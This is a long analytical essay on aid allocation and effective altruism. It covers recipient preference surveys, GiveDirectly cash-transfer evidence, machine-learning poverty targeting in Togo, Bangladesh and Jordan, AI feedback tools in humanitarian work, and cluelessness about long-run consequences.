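Funders, analysts and auditors can set an allocator's weights, estimates and fairness rules without speaking to a single recipient. Critics of effective altruism say this is what usually happens, because its followers mostly talk to each other and rarely to poor people or to the activists who work alongside them. Their alienation objection combines three complaints:

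- Allocators treat recipients as sites of impact, places where a donation produces a result, rather than as people with plans and opinions.
- Recipients have no say in what the aid is for.
- Recipients have no recourse when an allocator's choice harms them, meaning no way to get the decision changed or the loss made good.

Crary makes a version of the complaint about sites of impact in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), objecting that effective altruists treat who is helped as irrelevant. This is a weak objection to impartiality, since ignoring who people are also stops donors from favoring those who resemble them. It is a stronger objection to the attitude in popular books on effective altruism, which compare the donor to someone who carries a child out of a burning building. A rescuer doesn't need to ask the child anything, but an aid allocator often needs information that recipients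 have. For example, GiveWell has to estimate whether children are given their second and third days' malaria tablets, while a mother in Chad can say whether she gave them to her child.

Giving recipients a say matters more when their preferences are in doubt, as when an allocator has to choose between health and income, because reasonable people disagree about how to compare the two. Some preferences are clear. Few parents would refuse medicine for a child with malaria because a foreign charity had set the priorities.

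### What IDinsight asked

In 2018–19, IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the survey's two main kinds of question.

In one survey question, the surveyor described an imaginary disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a vaccine that would reduce this to 15. People said they would pay an average of $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. Since 200 people would need the vaccine to prevent one death, these answers imply a value of about $41,000 for averting a young child's death and $34,000 for averting an older person's.

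In the other, people chose between programs for their community. For example, one program would save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. The surveyors raised the number of cash transfers to see when people would choose them over saving one more child. About 54 percent switched to cash at some point and 8 percent always chose cash. The other 38 percent always chose to save more children, even when the alternative was $10 million in transfers.

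With both kinds of question, people valued saving lives more highly than GiveWell's staff had. They also gave priority to young children, though GiveWell had thought they might favor adults because adults earn money and care for others. GiveWell adopted higher weights in response, but these had no major effect on how it divided money among charities in 2019.

The exact figures are unreliable. Only about 34 percent of people could say which is the larger risk of death, 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000, which is worse than if they had all guessed. IDinsight based the vaccine results on the 62 percent who showed a basic grasp of the mathematics, but even they didn't offer twice as much for a vaccine that prevented twice as many deaths. In an early pilot, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, which cut the implied value of a life by a factor of about 15. A researcher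 could therefore get a very different value by changing the size of the risk in the question.

IDinsight tried to fix such problems in 2025 with pilots in Kenya and India. Its researchers asked people to explain the questions back to them, warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions unrealistically, gave them time to think, and tested ways of rewarding honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent. In the Kenyan sample, about a quarter of people said they would choose saving one more child over any number of cash transfers. IDinsight considers the Kenyan results broadly similar to those from 2019 and recommends keeping the 2019 method of asking what people would pay.

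### What a refusal means

The choices between programs implied an average value of about $91,000 for a young child's life, more than twice the figure from the vaccine question. Much of the difference comes from people who never accepted the cash.

A refusal could express a very strong preference, in which case the person would accept enough cash. People in poor countries generally pay little for preventive medicine, which gives some reason to doubt that the preference is so strong. But GiveWell points out that they may be misinformed about how well the medicine works.

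It could also express a principle. In 2019 some people said that life was sacred and couldn't be compared with cash, and IDinsight heard similar reasons in 2025. Someone might think a charity must save a child before it hands out money, and still spend their own money on school fees instead of a bednet. Their view is about what charities should do, so it makes little sense to average it with other people's prices.

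A person who refuses may also have misunderstood the question. But many people still refused in 2025, when IDinsight checked their understanding more carefully, so confusion probably isn't the main explanation. The form of the question seems to matter, though. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman who wasn't pregnant, nearly everyone refused the cash, even though no life was at stake. People engaged much better when the surveyors helped them picture the situation and asked what they would pay.

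People probably refuse for different reasons, and follow-up questions could help separate them. A surveyor could ask whether the person would choose the cash if the other program had only a 1 percent chance of saving a child. Someone who says yes accepts some trade-off between money and lives, at least when it is uncertain that a life would be saved. Someone who says no and explains why is more likely stating a principle.

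An allocator can also use the median answer instead of the mean. In 2019, 8 percent of people always chose cash and 54 percent switched to it, so the median person was among those who switched. The median is therefore the same whether the people who refused would have switched at 11,000 transfers or never. Each refusal counts as an answer above the median, so the allocator doesn't have to assign it an exact value.

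### Why a survey gives little power

IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* presents the surveys as a way of giving recipients power, and suggests that GiveWell might be among the world's most democratic private foundations. GiveWell deserves credit for asking recipients what they value, but it chose the questions, decided how much the answers should count, and can ignore them. When it set its weights for different ages in 2020, it gave donors the most say in how the weights varied with age and did not give recipients any.

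GiveWell says that how far to defer to recipients depends on whether wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, whether the allocator shares the moral views behind recipients' answers, and whether recipients know more about the facts, such as how much extra money improves their lives. These are good reasons for giving the answers less than full weight, but GiveWell still decides how much weight they get. A funder that wanted to give up some control could commit to a minimum weight on recipients' answers before seeing them.

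Even then, a survey would give recipients only a collective say in priorities, and no recourse. For example, a woman who told IDinsight in 2019 that she would rather save lives can't use her answer to challenge a program that fails her village in 2026.

### The evidence from Kenya

Cash lets each recipient decide how to use the aid. GiveDirectly's main program gives households in poor parts of five African countries a single unconditional payment of about $1,000. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) reports that 63 percent of recipients spent some of the money on housing, 62 percent on food, 36 percent on livestock and 9 percent on health care. GiveWell found no credible evidence that recipients buy more alcohol or cigarettes.

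*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports the most influential trial, in which GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive money. They also varied how many villages in each area received it, so that they could measure effects on people who got nothing. The transfers equaled more than 15 percent of the local economy. Each dollar led to about $2.50 of local economic activity, and prices barely rose.

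The $2.50 is the total, though it is sometimes mistaken for the benefit to neighbors. About 70 percent of it came from extra consumption by households that received no cash, according to GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers*. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly, but the team published its analysis plan in advance, and the findings held up when GiveWell paid for a reanalysis.

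Walker, Shankar and colleagues later collected records of more than 100,000 births in the same area for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025). Among households with a pregnancy while the payments were being made, 48 percent fewer babies died before their first birthday, or about 19 fewer per 1,000 births. Deaths before age five fell by 45 percent. The effect faded quickly when the cash arrived more than three months from the birth.

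Hospital births rose by 45 percent, and women in late pregnancy or the first three months after birth worked about 24 fewer hours a week. Survival improved in the households expected to gain least in money, apparently because some families used the cash for rest and care instead of investing it. This is the trial's best evidence for letting recipients decide. GiveDirectly didn't tell pregnant women to stop working, and a funder that chose families by expected income gains would have passed over many of those whose babies survived.

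### GiveWell's re-evaluation

In its 2024 re-evaluation, GiveWell raised its rating of GiveDirectly's program from 1 to roughly 3–4. The table shows the effect of each update in the countries with the smallest and largest increases.

| Estimate after each update | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Previous estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Benefits to neighbors | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fewer deaths | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Recipients' consumption before the cash | 2.2 | 3.1 |
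| How long the gains last | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Other benefits and harms | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Malawi rates higher mainly because GiveWell now thinks recipients there are poorer than those in Kenya, so the same money does them more good.

GiveWell lowered both estimates from Kenya. The trial's results imply that neighbors gained about 180 percent as much as recipients, but GiveWell assumed 60 to 70 percent because the Kenyan estimate was imprecise and four other studies of GiveDirectly's transfers had found no gains for neighbors or slight losses. GiveWell also halved the estimated reduction in child deaths, because the full figure implied that recipients' children were a third less likely to die than the average Kenyan child, though their families were still poorer than average.

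The reduction in child deaths raises the rating less than one might expect, because the program gives money to every household, not just those with babies. GiveWell calculates that $1 million reaches about 830 households with about 470 children under five, of whom 23 would otherwise die. Preventing 46 percent of those deaths costs about $100,000 per death averted, many times what GiveWell's top charities spend. Walker and colleagues calculate that cash given only to women in the last three months of pregnancy would be about as cost-effective as some health programs that the World Health Organization recommends.

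As of October 2024, GiveWell considered cash 30 to 40 percent as cost-effective as its marginal grants. Its bar has since fallen to 6, so cash, rated 3 to 4, now does half to two-thirds as much good per dollar as a program at the bar. This makes the discounts more important. GiveWell says cash would rate between 4 and 6 if it accepted either the full benefits to neighbors or the early results of a follow-up after five to seven years, which suggest that recipients' gains hardly fade. Either change would bring cash up to the bar in some countries. GiveWell gives the follow-up results little weight because outside experts haven't yet scrutinized them.

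GiveWell is also paying for attempts to improve the program. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) describes three pilots, which cost $4.6 million in total.

| Country | What the pilot adds or changes | GiveWell's rating | GiveDirectly's rating | Chance GiveWell funds more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Grants to local businesses before households get cash | 6 | 8 | 57% |
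| Mozambique | Focus on young adults in very poor villages | 5 | 8 | 36% |
| Uganda | New footbridges as well as cash | 4 | 6 | 20% |

In Malawi, GiveDirectly hopes that shops with money to stock up in advance will meet the new demand without raising prices. According to Mullich (2026), in *GiveDirectly*, that pilot is part of a randomized trial six times as large as the Kenyan study. It should therefore also help show whether the Kenyan results hold elsewhere. The other two pilots have no randomized comparison group, so if young Mozambicans are spending more three months after receiving $550, that will do little to show whether GiveDirectly was right to focus on them.

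GiveDirectly says the pilots test how to make cash more cost-effective as defined by GiveWell's weights. Recipients will still spend the money as they like, but they didn't set those weights, decide that young adults should have priority, or choose the villages. In Mozambique, GiveDirectly selected the villages with the help of AI and satellite images. Cash is a good answer to the complaint about sites of impact, and it gives people a say in how they use the aid, but not in who receives it, and no recourse if they are left out.

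### Public goods and adaptive preferences

Deferring to recipients doesn't always favor cash. People in IDinsight's surveys tended to value saving lives over cash transfers, so an allocator that follows their answers should move money towards malaria medicine. One that respects how people spend their own money might instead give cash, even though only 9 percent of GiveDirectly's recipients report spending any of it on health care.

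These positions are easier to reconcile if some of what people want is a public good, which benefits everyone nearby but which no household can buy alone. Suppose 100 households receive $1,000 each, and a footbridge costing $50,000 would be worth $1,500 to each of them. If each contributes $500, each ends up with $2,000 of value instead of $1,000. But a household that contributes when the others don't loses its $500, and one that keeps its money may get to use the bridge anyway, so the village may never build it.

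This is a good objection to giving only cash, but it doesn't justify choosing for people. For the same $100,000, a funder could offer the village either $1,000 per household or the bridge and $500 per household, and let the residents vote by secret ballot. That would give them more say than the Ugandan pilot, in which the funders chose the combination of bridges and cash.

Adaptive preferences raise a different worry about both surveys and cash. A preference is adaptive when people have come to want less because they expect less. A woman who has never been able to afford a hospital birth may say she doesn't need one, and if an allocator takes her at her word, her poverty becomes a reason to offer her less.

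The Kenyan trial suggests that allocators shouldn't be too quick to assume recipients have learned to want too little. Hospital births rose when families got money, so many women had probably wanted them before but couldn't pay. In IDinsight's pilots, nearly everyone valued access to family planning above any amount of cash, which also seems to count against that assumption, though neither result rules out adaptation. How a household spends a payment may also reflect the wishes of whoever controls its money, which is one reason to pay each adult separately, as GiveDirectly does in Malawi.

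The objection is also easy to abuse, because an allocator can call any preference it dislikes adaptive. The allocator should need some evidence that the preference depends on a lack of options, such as people changing their minds after they try the service or learn more about it. Even then, the remedy is usually to make the service cheap and explain it well, because overriding people's choices would bring back the complaint that they have no say.

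### AI interviewers and feedback lines

AI interviewers could make it much cheaper to ask recipients what they want, and could ask follow-up questions whenever someone refuses a trade-off. Studies cited in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that AI interviewers perform about as well as student interviewers but get less detailed answers than experts do. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI voice interviewers are already better than phone surveys with recorded menus. But they make transcription errors, often miss emotion, and ask follow-up questions of uneven quality, which are serious weaknesses in an interview about the death of a child.

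Most of that research concerns surveys in general. *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya*, by Koca, describes a more relevant trial. It would randomly assign 800 people to a call about vaccines from a human or an AI agent, and compare how honest and complete their answers are.

GiveDirectly has tried a chatbot with its recipients in Rwanda. According to GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026), 832 people used it 21,169 times between November 2025 and April 2026, to ask about business, marriage, sick children and the cash program itself. Some found it easier to confide in than a person. It worked less well in Kinyarwanda and with voice messages, and it sends people with dangerous problems to a human call center.

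One recipient asked the chatbot, "When will the support reach us? Since our neighbors have received it?" A chatbot can explain the schedule, but if the household was left off the list by mistake, someone has to be able to add it. In *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*, Pierluigi, de France and Weiss argue that people must be able to understand decisions, challenge them and get a response. Otherwise, AI feedback tools can amount to "participation washing", in which an organization appears to consult people who have no real influence.

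*Who gets heard?* (Amulo, Gelle and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call center in Somalia gave aid recipients recourse. Residents who depended on water deliveries called to complain that the water was salty. Action Against Hunger, which runs the line, contacted the supplier, which agreed to compensate them. The charity now writes the recommended water source into its contracts. Women operators answer the calls, and women called about twice as often as men, though many of those interviewed never spoke up in community meetings. An AI line might offer the same privacy, but the residents got compensation because the staff had influence over the supplier.

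Adding feedback channels doesn't create that influence. Aid groups in the Central African Republic have set up around 1,000 since 2019, yet the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *From feedback to action in the Central African Republic* reports that only 27 percent of recipients in a 2023 survey knew how to complain. Automation can also remove recourse that people would otherwise have. In *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska report hearing of people in Ukraine who were automatically disqualified from national support because their applications for international aid had failed. These applicants couldn't appeal or have their details removed from the database.

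An AI allocator therefore needs a human with the authority to reverse its decisions, and money set aside to pay households that were wrongly left out. If a system with $1 million pays $1,000 each to 1,000 households, it has nothing left for a household that proves it should have been included. If it pays 980 households and holds back $20,000, it can correct up to 20 such mistakes, then pay whatever remains to the next households on the list. A second copy of the same model shouldn't judge the appeals, because it would be likely to repeat the error.

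## Choosing recipients with machine learning

An allocator that gives cash has to decide which households get it, and in poor countries it seldom knows what anyone earns. Many people there work informally or grow their own food, so governments have no record of their income. The usual substitute is a proxy means test. A surveyor asks about things that tend to go with poverty, such as roof material and number of children, and a formula estimates the household's consumption from the answers. Since 2020, some programs have estimated poverty from phone records and satellite images instead, without visiting each household.

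### Building a poverty score

Togo's government started a cash program called Novissi in April 2020 for informal workers around the capital who had lost income in the Covid lockdown. Later that year, it extended the program to rural areas with GiveDirectly. They could afford to pay 29 percent of the people there, and Togo had no registry showing who was poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they chose recipients:

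1. They took existing estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometer square of the country, which other researchers had produced by applying machine learning to satellite images. They averaged these for each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, and the program covered the 100 poorest of 397.
2. They surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons, and estimated each person's poverty from the answers.
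3. They matched the answers to phone records, which show when and how long people call but not what they say. A machine learning model then learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty.
4. They used the model to score the other subscribers too. The program paid people who registered and whose scores put them among the poorest.

The scores were only a rough guide. Their correlation with people's measured wealth or consumption was between 0.41 and 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match.

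### Exclusion and inclusion errors

A program makes an exclusion error when it turns away a poor person, and an inclusion error when it accepts someone who isn't poor. Suppose 290 of 1,000 people are poor and a program has 290 places. If it gives 136 places to poor people, it makes 154 exclusion errors and 154 inclusion errors, because each poor person it misses leaves a place for someone better off. The exclusion error rate is 154 out of 290, or 53 percent.

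That was the rate for the phone method in rural Togo. The table compares the phone method with others, both there and in a simulated national program. The last two methods would have needed a full social registry, so the researchers could only simulate them.

| Method | Poorest 29% missed, rural program | Poorest 29% missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
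| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Ten-question scorecard | not tested | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

The phone method was clearly the best available for the rural program. Nationally, it barely beat choosing whole cantons and did slightly worse than paying farm workers. A proxy means test would have missed far fewer poor people, though the simulation assumed a freshly calibrated formula, and real ones get less accurate over time. The phone model does too. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the poor fell by 10 to 14 percent, which canceled most of the advantage over choosing by place.

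The rural error rates also depend on an imperfect measure of poverty. The researchers couldn't measure consumption over the phone, so they used a proxy means test to decide who was poor, and that test explained about 48 percent of the variation in consumption.

Registration probably excluded more poor people than the model did. About 40 percent of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded. If the poorest signed up at the same rates and the model then missed 53 percent of them, the program reached about 14 of every 100 of the poorest. A perfect model would have raised that to 29, while registering everyone and keeping the same model would have raised it to 47. These figures are rough because the causes of exclusion overlap, but helping people sign up would probably have reached more of the poorest than improving the model.

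J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed and cost-effectiveness of social protection* reports that the approach helped enroll 138,500 people in Togo, and that researchers have since adapted it for Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### Later results

In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) found that phone records identified extremely poor households in Afghanistan nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption and wealth.

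The results from Bangladesh were much weaker. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) studied a program in which GiveDirectly gave about $300 to each of 22,000 households in the south of the country. They measured consumption in 5,006 households and checked how many of the poorest 21 percent each method would have found. In the community method, 12 to 25 residents met and agreed which of their neighbors were worst off.

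| Method | Poorest 21% found | Cost per extra household screened | Gain compared with perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 32% | about $0 | 45.1% |
| Community meeting | 26% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | not estimated | 32.6% |

The last column allows for the cost of screening and assumes that money does more good for poorer people. An allocator that knew exactly who was poorest, at no cost, would score 100 percent.

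GiveDirectly's claim that the phone method "matched survey-based methods" in this pilot is too generous. The proxy means test found 52 percent of the poorest households and a ten-question scorecard found 42 percent. Only households' ratings of their neighbors did about as badly as the phone method, finding 31 percent.

One likely reason for the poor result is that the program covered a small area where most people have similar incomes, so a model had smaller differences to detect. When the same researchers applied their calculation to Togo, the phone method did slightly better than the proxy means test, achieving 68.1 percent of the possible gain compared with 65.7 percent. A survey would have cost about $312,000 out of a $5 million budget, leaving $78 for each recipient instead of $82.

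Satellite images seem more useful as an addition to surveys than as a replacement. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that in Togo, setting payments from satellite data alone would cost 18 percent more than using survey data, and that adding satellite data to the survey would lower costs by 6 percent.

### When better targeting pays

Suppose a transfer produces 3 units of value for a poor household and 1 unit for a better-off one. With a rough method, half of 1,000 transfers reach poor households, which gives 500 × 3 + 500 × 1 = 2,000 units. A better method raises the share to 65 percent, which gives 650 × 3 + 350 × 1 = 2,300 units, or 2.3 per transfer. At that rate, 870 transfers do as much good as the original 1,000, so the better method is worth paying for if it costs no more than about 130 transfers.

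The amount of screening this pays for depends on the size of the transfers. The table assumes that the allocator must screen 5,000 households to choose its recipients and that the rough method is free.

| Size of transfer | Value of 130 transfers | Most worth paying per household screened |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,600 | $0.52 |
| $100 | $13,000 | $2.60 |
| $300 | $39,000 | $7.80 |

A survey is worth buying for transfers of $100 or more if it costs $1.25, the price in Bangladesh, but only for the $300 transfers if it costs $4, the median in earlier research. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) models a similar choice in Ethiopia, where surveying a household costs about an eighth as much as a transfer, so for every eight surveys, roughly one fewer household receives a transfer.

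The gain also depends on the 3-to-1 ratio. If a transfer is worth 1.5 units to the poor household and 1 to the other, the better method is worth only about 57 transfers. Confusing a household just above the poverty line with one just below it does even less harm.

In Bangladesh, the survey was easily worth its price. It cost about $131,000 more than the phone method. If transfers are worth three times as much to the poorest households, raising the share that reaches them from 32 to 52 percent is worth nearly $1 million, or almost a fifth of the $5 million budget.

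Aiken and colleagues compared budgets for cash aid in 95 countries with the number of households each would have to screen, assuming a survey costs $4 per household. A proxy means test was the better choice for 66 countries and the phone method for 10. For the other 19, the better choice depended on whether phone records there predict poverty as well as in Togo or as badly as in Bangladesh. The calculation leaves out speed, which can matter more than accuracy after a disaster. GiveDirectly says its phone-based programs often deliver cash four to eight times faster than conventional aid.

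The scores contain errors whichever method an allocator uses. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that programs usually assign transfers as if their income estimates were exact. But because of the optimizer's curse, the lowest estimates tend to be too low, so an allocator that pays more to households with lower scores should first shrink the scores toward the mean.

### People without phones or explanations

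A model that relies on phone records can't score people who have none. In Bangladesh, this was a minor problem, since only 4 percent of households had no phone and they were no poorer than the rest. In rural Togo, 71 percent of men but only 33 percent of women owned a phone in 2018–19. The Togo researchers found that their scores didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they tested only households with phone records. A program could set aside some places for people without phones and use a short survey to choose who gets them.

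Recipients may also find the method hard to understand or accept. GiveDirectly admits that recipients had trouble following its first explanation of how it used AI. In October 2024, the Bangladesh researchers surveyed 1,100 households in villages that had received both phone-based transfers and smaller ones allocated by community meetings. People were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one, although the community process found fewer of the poorest. The comparison is weak because the two programs ran at different times and the organizers had explained almost nothing about the phone method. Still, households can't challenge a decision effectively without being told what it was based on.

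### The dispute over Jordan's algorithm

Jordan's Takaful program, which the World Bank helps to finance, uses government records and applicants' own answers, not phone data. The National Aid Fund, the agency that runs it, first removes households that don't meet its basic rules, then ranks the rest using 57 indicators of poverty. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), based on 70 interviews, argues that these indicators misjudge many poor families:

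- Using more electricity or water can lower a family's chances, though poor families may have badly insulated homes and old appliances.
- A car counts against a family. One woman in a very poor village said hers needed its car to carry water but sometimes couldn't afford the diesel.
- If a Jordanian woman is married to a foreigner, the formula treats her household as one person, because it ignores family members who aren't citizens.
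- Applicants said they could apply only if their stated expenses matched their income. A coffee shop worker who earned less than he spent had to adjust his figures to get through.

The Fund replied that it automatically disqualified a family only for owning a newer car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200). It said applicants could report expenses up to about 20 percent above their income, and that it had set this limit because many had claimed high expenses and no income. It refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and constantly changing. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programs, and its 2024 publication *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* still describes the Fund's cash program as best practice.

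These replies don't answer the main complaint. Interviews can show how the formula goes wrong but not how often, and outsiders can't work out the error rate while the Fund keeps the weights secret. Even if the Fund worries that applicants would game a published formula, it could show the weights to an independent auditor, publish the formula's error rates, and tell rejected families which of their records counted against them.

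A better formula would still leave most applicants without help. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Human Rights Watch therefore wants Jordan to replace scoring with benefits for everyone in certain groups, such as children and old people, at an estimated first-year cost of 280 million dinars, or less than 1 percent of GDP. This would avoid most disputes about who is poor, but it would need a larger budget. In a simulation for rural Togo, dividing $4 million equally among all 154,238 registered people would have given each about $26. Every targeting method did more good than this equal split when the researchers chose the number of recipients well.

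It is unclear from recent figures how many poor Jordanians the program misses. In *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?*, Alhawarin and Selwaness (2026) report that only 16 percent of the poorest tenth of Jordanian households received social assistance in 2025, but they warn that their survey probably didn't capture Takaful. The survey found that 5 percent of Jordanian households received assistance, while the news site Zawya cites a report by the Fund that monthly payments reached 13 percent of the population that year.

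Applicants can appeal by phone, online or at a branch. The National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) says the complaints system received around 352,000 cases between November 2020 and September 2024 and resolved more than 98 percent. That total includes simple questions, and a "resolved" case isn't necessarily one in which the Fund changed its decision. An outside evaluation completed in early 2022 found that 80 percent of users were satisfied overall, but that few people knew about the system and replies were slow. Jordan's Ministry of Planning has since issued a *Request for Expressions of Interest* for a consultant to test and introduce a new formula.

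### What humanitarian agencies use AI for

Humanitarian agencies now mostly describe using AI for tasks other than choosing recipients. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reports that the World Food Programme plans to test remote-controlled trucks for dangerous routes in Uganda in 2028. The UN refugee agency has an AI assistant that helps refugees' lawyers find the relevant law. Disha, a UN initiative, uses phone data to track where people flee in a disaster and satellite images to assess damaged buildings.

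The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* says the charity uses AI in 20 projects. *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026), by the charity's research chief, describes several of them, including an assistant that drafts answers to questions from people in crisis. Over six months of testing, the share of its answers that met the charity's standards rose from 52 to 77 percent. Because nearly a quarter still failed, staff check every answer, and the most sensitive questions never go to the model.

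GiveDirectly (2024) lists choosing recipients as one of its three main uses of machine learning, along with responding early to disasters and monitoring economic conditions where it works.

Predictions can also determine who gets help even when nobody describes them as choosing recipients. The International Rescue Committee is preparing a pilot in Somalia that uses satellite images to find children missing from census records, so that vaccination teams can reach them. Annan expects it to find 10 to 20 percent more children and says it could cut the cost per child by 25 percent. But if the teams go only where the resulting map shows children, any it misses will stay unvaccinated, and the charity won't learn of the mistake. The charity could check for such errors by sending a few teams to places chosen at random, including some where the map shows no children.

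## Unforeseeable long-run effects

GiveWell's estimate for malaria medicine leaves out what the surviving children's own children and grandchildren will do, and everything that follows from that. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such later effects make up nearly all of an act's consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out his argument roughly like this:

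1. An act that changes who comes into existence usually has vast effects that nobody can foresee.
2. Many important acts change who will exist, and many trivial ones lead to acts that do.
3. So the foreseeable effects of most acts are a drop in the ocean of their total effects.

Anyone who judges acts by all their consequences faces cluelessness, the inability to say whether an act's unforeseen effects make it better or worse than another. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, repeats a story about Johann Kühberger, who said he had once rescued another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

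### When unknown effects cancel

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains why an act's effects don't fade over time. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a slight delay changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

The good and bad effects also won't cancel out exactly. If an act has a million later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will typically be about 800 in one direction or the other, which is far more than the value of helping someone across a road.

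But the effects can still cancel in expectation. For every way that helping the old lady could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that not helping her could. If the two are equally likely, they add nothing to the expected value of helping, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that borrows his title, also argues that unforeseeable effects, however large, don't change which act has the higher expected value.

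Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single color, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives a probability of one half that it is red, while dividing them into ten colors gives one tenth. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false but argues that some narrower version must be true, since doctors rely on one when they interpret medical trials. In the road case, each story has an exact counterpart, so it is clear which possibilities to pair. That seems to answer Lenman's objection there, although *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction between this kind of case and harder ones.

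### When they don't: averting children's deaths

Greaves calls the road case simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, an allocator has some reason to think one option's indirect effects will be much better, some reason to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is preventing children's deaths.

| What averting deaths may change | Arguments on one side | Arguments on the other |
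|---|---|---|
| Later births | Parents who expect their children to survive have fewer, so the population doesn't grow and may even shrink | Births fall by less than one for each death averted, so the population grows |
| Population | More people produce more inventions, and extra lives worth living may be good in themselves | More people put more strain on natural resources and wildlife |
| Economic growth | Healthier children become more productive adults | Some researchers find no such gain |
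| Animal farming | More people, and richer ones, eat more farmed animals, many of which suffer | Farms replace wild habitat, and many wild animals may suffer too |

The first three rows draw on research that Mogensen reviewed in 2019. The studies of births use different methods with different weaknesses, so an allocator can't just go with the majority. Suppose program A, the malaria medicine from the running example, averts 200 deaths. If parents have half a child fewer for each death averted, the population ends up 100 larger. If they have 1.2 fewer, it ends up 40 smaller. Even an allocator who knew which figure was right would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. Aid's possible effects on governments are disputed in a similar way.

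Unlike the stories about the old lady, these effects can't be matched with equally likely opposites. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few rest on different reasons, and no sensible principle requires us to treat them as equally likely to be right just because neither is conclusive.

The long-run effects may also be enormous, because population and technology could affect the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a change of two trillionths of a percentage point would matter as much as the 200 lives program A saves. Nobody can predict the effect of malaria medicine on extinction risk that precisely.

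### A range instead of a number

An allocator with imprecise credences assigns an uncertain claim the set of all probabilities that are reasonable given its evidence, rather than a single probability.

In the running example, A produces 25,400 units of value and B, the cash program, produces 10,000, a direct advantage of 15,400 for A. Suppose that A's indirect effects are worth either 100,000 units more than B's or 100,000 units less, and that *p* is the probability that they are worth more. The expected difference in indirect effects is then 100,000 × (2*p* − 1). If the evidence is consistent with any *p* from 0.25 to 0.8, this difference is anywhere from −50,000 to +60,000. Adding the direct advantage gives a total between −34,600 and +75,400. A is better only if *p* is above 0.423, and the evidence is consistent with values on either side of that threshold.

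What the allocator may do then depends on its decision rule. In the table, B is worth exactly 10,000 units and A anywhere from −24,600 to 85,400. (In reality cash has uncertain indirect effects too.)

| Rule | What the rule permits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option, unless a single alternative is better on every reasonable probability | Either |
| Liberal rule | Any option that is best on at least one reasonable probability | Either |
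| Restrictive rule | Only an option that is best on every reasonable probability | Neither |
| Worst-case rule | The option whose lowest expected value is highest | B |
| Midpoint rule | The option whose range has the highest midpoint | A |

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. GiveWell estimated at the time that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that at least one reasonable set of beliefs about the long run favors Make-A-Wish. If so, maximality permits someone who cares only about doing the most good to give to either charity.

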